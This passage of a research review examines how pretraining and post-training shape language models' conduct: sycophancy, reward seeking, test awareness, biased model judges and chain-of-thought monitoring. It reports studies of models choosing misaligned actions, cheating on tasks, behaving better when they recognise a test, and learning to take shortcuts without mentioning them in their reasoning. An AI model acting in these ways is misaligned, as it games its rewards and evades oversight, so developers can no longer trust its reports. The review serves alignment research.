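Scale also did little to improve how models responded to questions that lacked a necessary fact. This may be a failure of behavior more than of understanding, since newer reasoning models often identified the missing fact early and then continued anyway. The first premise is therefore roughly right for implicature but unproven for understanding in general.

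### Does post-training determine conduct?

Post-training does change how models behave. Preference optimisation made models' grounding acts agree less with people's, supervised fine-tuning made models much more validating when users asked for advice, and most of the tuned models were more overconfident than their base versions.

But base models also defer to claims in a prompt, copy the previous speaker's style and state their confidence badly. Murthy and colleagues also found that a model's starting point may affect how it balances honesty and kindness more than the choice of preference data does. None of these results shows what would happen if developers deliberately changed the pretraining text.

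Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may predict that an AI assistant will behave that way. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They removed most of that text from one model's training data. For two others, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

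They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from articles and similar sources, but not those from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios (%) | Textbook scenarios (%) |
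|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference also persisted after post-training. After the same SFT and DPO, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

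This is strong evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's later behavior, but the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The researchers had about 2,800 documents depicting good behavior written for each article scenario, so the model had trained on descriptions of almost exactly the choices it faced. The textbook scenarios are a better test, though they cover similar risks. Choosing between two described actions is also easier than behaving well in a long exchange, and sycophancy was only one of the topics tested, along with others such as deception and power-seeking.

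The comparison with post-training was also uneven, because the synthetic documents dealt with the risks in the test, while most of the safety examples in the post-training data dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training aimed at the same risks might have closed more of the gap.

Pretraining on text about bad behaviour does not always make a model behave worse. After post-training, the model pretrained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that when a model represents bad behaviour more clearly, post-training may remove that behaviour more easily. If so, the effect of a pretraining text depends on the post-training that follows.

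### Post-training as the choice of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, since predicting a novel or a forum thread requires predicting what different people will say, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

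In the persona account, pretraining supplies the candidate personas and post-training selects among them. The account also implies that selecting for one trait can bring others with it. If friendly people in the training text tend to avoid contradicting others, a developer who selects for friendliness may also get a model that tends to agree with users. This could help explain why training for warmth also made models more likely to accept users' false beliefs.

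Marks and colleagues recommend putting more good examples of AI characters into the training data. The experiment with synthetic documents is consistent with this advice, but other explanations could fit its results equally well. For example, a model might have learned which kind of option is usually right in such scenarios without forming a general idea of an AI's character.

The account may also become less accurate as post-training grows. Anthropic says it is an open question whether post-training gives a model goals beyond those of the character it plays, and notes that longer post-training might make models less like characters. Evidence from models with little reinforcement learning may therefore lead us to overestimate how much of a future chatbot's behavior comes from pretraining.

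### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that is visible in a model's replies, the equation is

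change in trait level = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies that show the trait more strongly tend to have a higher ω. Suppose half of a model's replies follow a user's hint, so *s* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If a training step makes the hint-following replies 10 per cent more probable and the others 10 per cent less probable, the average of ω*s* is 0.55. Subtracting the average of ω times the average of *s*, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.05, which equals the rise in the share of hint-following replies from 50 to 55 per cent.

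The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy, but it could also be a sensible use of evidence by a model that has not learned to please anyone. With four options, a model that cannot do the arithmetic is right 25 per cent of the time if it guesses and 50 per cent of the time if it follows suggestions that are right half the time. In either case, the model would unhelpfully agree with a user who held a false belief, and a developer who checked only the reward would not notice the cause.

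The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict which traits will go along with high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, aims to measure the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to let researchers test explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Agreeing with the user raises reward in some tasks and lowers it in others, but working out what the grader will score highly could raise it in all of them.

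*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, reasoning about the reward becomes dominant by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that post-training determines conduct, because it implies that reinforcement learning can overcome almost any tendency left by pretraining.

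Tests on real models have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate this in Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the failed replication does not refute the original finding, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always have this effect.

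### Why the starting point still matters

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait linked to high reward could not spread if none of the possible replies showed it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that what a model explores likewise determines which motives the reward can affect.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* goes further and examines behaviours that earn the same reward. In its model, each training step adds to a behaviour's score an amount proportional to

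probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a model gives a frank, correct answer 30 per cent of the time, a flattering, correct answer 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The score of the frank answer rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and that of the flattering answer by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After one update with a step size of 1, their probabilities are about 38 and 11 per cent. Frank answers were 3 times as common as flattering ones and are now about 3.4 times as common, though both get the same reward. If flattering answers had been more common than frank ones at the start, the same reward would have made them even more common relative to frank ones.

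A difference in reward can reverse this. Geodesic also modelled a task that honest effort solves 80 per cent of the time and cheating always solves. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns honest effort, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. A good start therefore protects a model for longer when the reward is neutral than when it favours the bad behaviour.

These are toy models with three possible behaviours, and Geodesic does not present them as proof about language models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real language models, concluding that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. If the toy models are roughly right, which stage "largely determines" a disposition depends on the rewards. Pretraining should matter most for habits that don't affect reward, and post-training for habits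 that raise or lower it, even if no one intended them to.

### Where a trait arises and where it is cheapest to change

The stage at which a trait arises may not be the easiest or most reliable place to change it, so even if post-training did determine conduct, researchers would not always have to work there. Similarly, short-sightedness usually comes from the shape of the eye, but most people correct it with glasses.

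For example, post-training harms calibration, but raising the sampling temperature largely repaired it in some early models without retraining. Base models already defer to claims in a prompt, but a developer could reduce this in post-training with examples of polite disagreement.

Knowing which training stage produced a behavior may not show what to change, either. DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic, but a search of the preference data found no sycophancy to remove.

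Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained each base model on about 550 billion tokens and used about 4 billion for SFT, so repeating pretraining to test an idea takes nearly 140 times as many tokens as repeating SFT. The gap is smaller for midtraining, which used 50 billion tokens, and adding the good examples only at that stage captured most of the benefit.

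It also matters whether cheap changes last. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks may have to correct the same fault repeatedly, so an expensive change to the base model could cost less in the long run.

The argument also leaves out harm that comes from an ability itself. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones with the same chat training, so a developer may need to consider persuasion before deciding how large a model to build.

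### Better preference data and rewards

The best case for working on preferences and rewards is that they act directly on what a model tends to do, and the effects can spread well beyond the training examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training data, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

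Developers may soon be able to try many more such methods. Anthropic had AI agents devise post-training methods for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception. The agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers without reducing capability, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

However, the results may depend on the model and data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced OpenAI's main findings on GPT-OSS-20B with open data, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

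Training can also produce traits that it doesn't directly reward. A reward for correct answers can teach a model to follow suggestions, and a reward for truthful answers could have other side effects. A model may also do the right thing because it expects a grader to check. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't because it would probably be caught. A chatbot that criticises bad essays because it expects to be checked might flatter users when it expects no check.

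### Curated pretraining text

Curating the pretraining text can influence how a model behaves in situations that post-training never covers. It could also affect which of several equally rewarded habits reinforcement learning strengthens. It seems to reduce general ability only slightly, since Tice and colleagues found that it lowered average scores on seven tests by at most 4 percentage points.

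Nobody has yet shown that training on documents written to teach good behavior improves when a model asks questions or how it words its doubts. Stories in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers are fairly easy to write in bulk. It is harder to write documents that teach a model when a vague request needs a question, because the answer depends on small details of the conversation. Ordinary text had taught the base Llama model to ask for clarification, but not when to do so.

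Pretraining text also cannot make up for a bad reward indefinitely. If users' ratings favour flattery, the toy models imply that starting with a frank base model will delay flattery but not prevent it. Curated text therefore makes more sense as an addition to good rewards than as a substitute for them.

### Training communicative skills directly

Some failures that look like bad dispositions are partly failures of skill. For example, rewarding a model for asking more questions will not help much if it cannot tell which requests are unclear. Training the missing skill directly can help, as it did in PragReST for implied meaning and in CollabLLM for clarifying questions.

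Developers can also train a chatbot's manner as a whole, which is called character training. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces part of its history to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own replies and to produce preference data. One principle concerns whether an answer is truthful. Such a list could include "ask when a wrong guess would waste the user's time", but the model would still need the skill to recognise those cases.

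The main weakness of direct training is that its effects can be narrow. Training on explanations of a Chinese court drama hardly helped on an English test, and CollabLLM began asking needless questions about clear requests. Understanding people better also helps a model flatter them. A model that learns to detect a student's anxiety about an essay can phrase its criticism more kindly or make its praise more convincing.

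Direct training is the best option when a model asks the wrong question or misjudges what a user knows, because neither a different character nor a stronger reward for honesty teaches the missing skill. When a model can already recognise a weak essay but praises it anyway, better rewards are the natural place to start, since developers can test several versions for the price of one new base model. Adding good examples in midtraining is worth trying to improve behaviour in situations developers cannot foresee, provided they then test that behaviour in conversation, not only by asking the model to choose between two described actions.

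## What to test and monitor, and at which stage

A chatbot that praises a student's unclear essay might have picked up the habit from its pretraining text, its SFT examples, its preference data or a later reward. The praise would look the same in each case, so testing only the finished chatbot can reveal the fault but not which stage of training caused it.

The stages also change at different times. A company may keep one base model for months and update the post-training every few weeks. If understanding mostly follows scale and conduct mostly follows post-training, an overseer should start with different tests after each kind of change:

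| What changed | What to test first |
|---|---|
| Base model | implied meaning, persuasion, calibration of answer probabilities, recognition of tests |
| SFT examples | validation of users, range of styles, response to missing details |
| Preference data or reward model | clarifying questions, hedging, giving way to objections |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | unanswerable questions, guessing, pleasing the grader |

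These are only priorities, because base models already defer to claims in a prompt and post-training can make a model more persuasive. It would be a mistake to require new tests only for larger models, because that rule would not have required tests of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Testing every checkpoint

Giving the same prompts to matched checkpoints from each training stage shows where a habit appears or disappears. For example, the base model might point out the flaw in 35 per cent of unclear essays, the SFT version in 55 per cent, the DPO version in 30 per cent and the final version in 32 per cent. The drop after DPO would give the developer reason to check the preference pairs. Comparing only the base and final models would suggest that post-training had little effect, because DPO reversed the gain from SFT.

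A drop after DPO may not recur in another model, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. If DPO has the same effect before and after GRPO, that effect is more likely to come from DPO itself.

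Few developers could afford five versions of a large model, but even one extra version can be informative. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that allowed cheating, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly, so the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits.

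The team does not extend this to other model families, and Olmo 3 is a reason for caution because its agreement with users' opinions rose most during the final reinforcement learning stage. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, which would require testing the base models too.

It helps to measure what a model represents internally as well as what it writes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well Olmo 2 7B recalled information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 and 48 after the later stages. In a separate Olmo 3 run, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code lowered recall from 59 to 51 per cent, but a probe trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity showed no clear decline. The model may still have held the information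 but stopped using it, whereas its written answers alone would have suggested a loss of understanding.

Knowing which training stage caused a problem may not make it easy to fix. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing bad examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion and confusion about the date, both of which appeared in Gemini after SFT alone.

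### What developers report by stage

Published safety reports mostly describe the finished model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company ran all its evaluations on one near-final checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results for the final version unless it states otherwise, though it also describes some behaviour of earlier versions and some tests of a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

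That card does contain one comparison of the kind an overseer needs. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the card, reports that Anthropic compared the base and post-trained models on transcripts flagged for concerning behaviour. On the card's measure, post-training increased cheating on tasks by 0.35 and overeager actions by 0.25, and reduced destructive actions by 0.13. The flagged transcripts are not a sample of ordinary use, so these figures are more reliable for the direction of the changes than for their size. The comparison also includes no checkpoint between the two models, so it doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the changes.

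Helpful-only versions are useful for measuring abilities that a chatbot would normally refuse to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This is the right way to test whether a model could persuade people at scale, but such a version can't substitute for a base model because it has still been post-trained.

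Outside groups test leading models before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several, including government organisations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of AI research ability by METR, an AI safety research group. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for several risks, including harmful manipulation. But the Mythos Preview card's description of outside testing mentions only "the model", not a base version, and it is unclear whether any outside tester of a leading commercial model gets one.

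Without access to a chatbot's base and SFT versions, an evaluation body can report that the chatbot flatters people but cannot check the developer's explanation of why. The developer could solve this without handing over the weights, either by letting testers send prompts to the base, SFT and final versions on its own computers, or by running the testers' prompts itself and publishing the results for each stage.

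### Why comprehension scores are weak evidence of conduct

A multiple-choice question shows the model that something needs interpreting and lists the right interpretation among the options. In conversation, the model has to notice the problem unaided and then choose to act on it. A model could correctly label every vague request in a test and still answer nearly all of them without asking for clarification. Sieker and Zarrieß's comparison of models as speakers and listeners found that judging an item correctly does not reliably predict replying to it correctly.

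A test of speaking therefore has to let the model write freely, and it needs a comparison that a simple bias cannot satisfy. For the essay, researchers could use a clear and an unclear version, each with and without the student's remark, "I think this is my best work." These invented figures are the shares of replies that criticise the argument:

| Student's message | Unclear essay (%) | Clear essay (%) |
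|---|---|---|
| Asks for feedback | 80 | 20 |
| Asks for feedback and calls it their best work | 50 | 15 |

Without the remark, the model criticises unclear essays 60 points more often than clear ones. The remark cuts that difference to 35 points, so the student can learn less about an essay's clarity from whether the model criticises it.

Conversations should also continue for several turns to include the user's answers and objections. Scoring should depend on what the reply does, such as naming the unclear step in the argument, rather than its tone, because a reply can be blunt without offering useful criticism, or offer it warmly.

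Measuring small changes takes many conversations. Suppose a model asks for clarification after 10 per cent of vague requests before a training stage and 13 per cent after it. With 500 conversations at each checkpoint, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 2,000 at each, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Something that happens on average once in 500 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of that length.

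### Models as judges

People cannot read thousands of replies at every checkpoint, so researchers increasingly use language models to score them. Models that are better at understanding what people mean are better at scoring, because a judge has to recognize, for example, that "You've clearly put a lot of work into this" avoids a student's question. But a judge trained on similar data to the model it scores may favor the same qualities in a reply.

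*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open models. Each family judged pairs of answers from all four, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism was towards other models in the same family.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks the others. That made Qwen look strongly biased, by 16 points, and Yi not biased at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest, so the comparison mixed up bias and quality. Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether a family's answers did better with a related judge than with unrelated ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, with ties counted as half:

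| Family that wrote the answers | Related judge (%) | Average of other judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 |

Every model family scored higher when the judge was a relative, by 6.7 points on average. Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges gave a typical probability of about 50 per cent to each token in a relative's answer, compared with 25 per cent for other answers. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated favouritism by 61 per cent, but this correlation does not prove that judges chose answers because they were familiar.

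The order of the answers affected the judges' verdicts more than model family did. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs, while the mix of families on the panel changed 18.5 per cent of results relative to a panel with all four families equally represented. The judges were fairly small models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Evidence on other judges is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but that Llama and Mistral models did not favour answers from related models. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, telling Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript raised the scores they gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests that the label has little effect on these judges, but they could still prefer Claude's style.

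Post-training may strengthen such preferences. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how confidently Olmo 3 32B predicted its own text and that of other models. The base model showed no difference. After SFT, the model was more confident about its own text when it appeared as the assistant's reply, and after DPO the same was true in other formats. If judges also give higher scores to text they predict confidently, a post-trained judge could favour later checkpoints partly because their writing is more like its own. A test of training stages should therefore use judges from other developers, show them each pair of responses in both orders, and compare their choices with people's at every stage.

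A varied panel cannot remove a bias that all its members share. The method used by Awuni and colleagues detects only differences between judges, so it would miss a preference for replies that validate the user if all four families shared it. The model that supplied the reward also should not judge the result. If it prefers long, sympathetic feedback, training on its scores will produce more of that feedback, and it will then score the change as an improvement. Human judgments of specific facts, such as whether the reply mentioned the flaw in the essay, are a better check than another general rating.

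### Models that recognise a test

A model that can work out why a speaker mentions a detail may also work out that a strange question is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, good results will overstate how well it behaves with ordinary users.

Early evidence suggested that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside 15 tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the difference between test and ordinary prompts was easier to detect in larger models. The main analysis excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend.

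In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared more sizes within each family and got a different result. The internal signal rose and fell with size in Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 2 it weakened, from an AUC of 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Size may still change how models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models relied mostly on a prompt's format, while the larger ones it tested relied more on its context. That would make superficial changes to a test less useful as models grow.

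Manek also asked the models directly whether prompts came from a test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had one of the strongest internal signals in its family but answered correctly only 47.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. If a model denies recognising a test, or doesn't mention it, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised it.

Training stage seems to matter as well as size. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints and found the internal distinction already present in the base models. It became clearer after SFT and then stayed about the same. These are the shares of replies to an honesty test in which a judge found some sign, usually a weak one, that the model thought it was being tested:

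| Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | Final reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Part of the rise may come from post-trained models writing out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to mention a test. None of these studies compared test recognition with skill at implicature or irony, so it is plausible but unproven that improvement in those skills causes the rise.

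The most capable models recognise tests often enough to affect how developers interpret the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal signs of test awareness were linked to a choice Claude Mythos 5.2 made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

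Anthropic estimated how test awareness affected Mythos Preview's behavior. According to the third-party summary, the model cooperated more with misuse when researchers dampened its internal signs of test awareness, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its misuse test results therefore probably made it look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

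Communicative dispositions could be especially sensitive to whether a prompt looks like a test. A request that leaves out one obvious detail looks like one, so a model might ask for the detail there but guess when a hurried student leaves it out. The best check is to compare test results with anonymised conversations from real use, as Google DeepMind did with its user prompts. If a model asks for clarification in 40 per cent of vague test requests but in 5 per cent of similar real ones, the developer should trust the second figure.

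### When training changes only what a model writes

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. The reasoning is useful only if the model has no incentive to leave things out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

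Hacking-related terms in the reasoning, a measure of how openly the model discussed shortcuts, fell by 61 per cent. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further finding from Google's safety report, that features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common during training. The model had therefore not become more honest. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

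This small run did not contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60 per cent of the time and receives a reward of 1 for success, while a shortcut always receives 1. If the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the average reward is 0.6 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions and 1 for one it doesn't. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour the unmentioned shortcut. If the developer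 could detect the shortcut in the solution itself and subtract 0.5 there, both kinds of shortcut would receive 0.5 and the honest attempt would have the highest average reward.

The same problem can arise with ordinary replies. Penalising phrases such as "brilliant essay" may stop a chatbot from using them without making it point out that the essay's argument is unclear. Rewarding "I'm not sure" may add hedges to right and wrong answers alike. Developers have to base the reward on whether the criticism is correct or the doubt is justified, and they should monitor the same thing.

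Developers should also record what information goes into each reward calculation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to this calculation. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. Tests of the finished models might never have revealed it, but an automatic check of the text going into the calculation could have caught it on the first day of training.
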